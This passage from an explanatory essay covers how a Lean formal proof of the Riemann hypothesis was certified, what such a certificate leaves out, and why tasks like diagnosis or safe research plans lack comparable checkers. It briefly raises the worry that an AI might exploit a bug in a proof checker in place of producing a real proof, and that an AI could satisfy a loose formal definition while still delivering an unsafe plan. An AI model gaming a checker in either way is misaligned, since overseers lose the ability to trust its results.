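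The proof is in Lean, a language for writing formal proofs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the rules. It doesn't estimate how likely a step is to be right, so it needs no past cases with known answers.

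The day after the release, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics. The certification rests on four checks:

1. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
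4. Several independent checkers accept the proof.

Computers can do the last three checks. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The first check needs people, because no program can tell whether a formal statement matches what they had in mind. Here the statement was short. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year earlier, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.

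Skipping that first check can be a serious mistake. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), as quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that for about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed could easily have trusted a main theorem that the code didn't verify.

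People also have to trust the checker. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, including some in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner had not seen one do so without being asked. In response, Breitner built a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, and the community used it on the Riemann proof.

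A formal proof therefore combines the two routes, because it explains why the theorem is true in a form that a separate program can check completely. It is like the path through the maze, except that a computer traces the steps and the person only has to check that the formal statement is the one they wanted proved.

### What the certificate leaves out

Two months before that proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies' race to solve famous problems. Their declaration, published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because it usually required new ideas, which other mathematicians then simplified and taught. A certificate that a statement is true doesn't provide new ideas or make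 them easier to understand.

In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that understanding gives mathematics its value but argues that what counts as understanding changes over time. Some human proofs already run to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb, and interpreting an AI's output may take many people.

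The two sides disagree about what will happen to mathematics, but neither position gives a reason to doubt the certificate. An engineer who only needs to know whether a theorem is true can rely on the certificate without understanding the proof, but a mathematician who wants to use the proof's ideas on another problem still needs an explanation.

### Why most tasks have no such checker

A proof checker works because a proof contains everything needed to judge it, which a diagnosis does not. Whether a patient has pneumonia depends on the state of her lungs, and logic alone can't establish that from the numbers in an X-ray image. Even a valid argument could start from a false premise, such as one based on a mislabelled scan. Forecasts have the same problem because the events they predict haven't happened yet.

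For other tasks, people can't write down exactly what they want. An overseer may want a research plan to be safe or a summary to be fair, but nobody has a formal definition of either word that covers every case. If she wrote a simpler definition, an AI could satisfy it and still produce an unsafe plan or an unfair summary.

Software is closer to mathematics, but proofs usually cover only part of it. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a complete blogging website written in the same language as the Riemann proof. Its answer to whether such a site can be correct by construction is "Partly". Lean checks proofs of a few properties whenever the code builds, and most of the rest is ordinary engineering. Standard tests send requests to the site and click through its pages, but they cover only the situations someone thought to include.

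An overseer can still ask for proof of the property that matters most, for instance that a program never shows one user's private messages to another. She can rely on that proof without reading the code, but she has to read the stated property and decide whether it rules out every kind of leak she is worried about.
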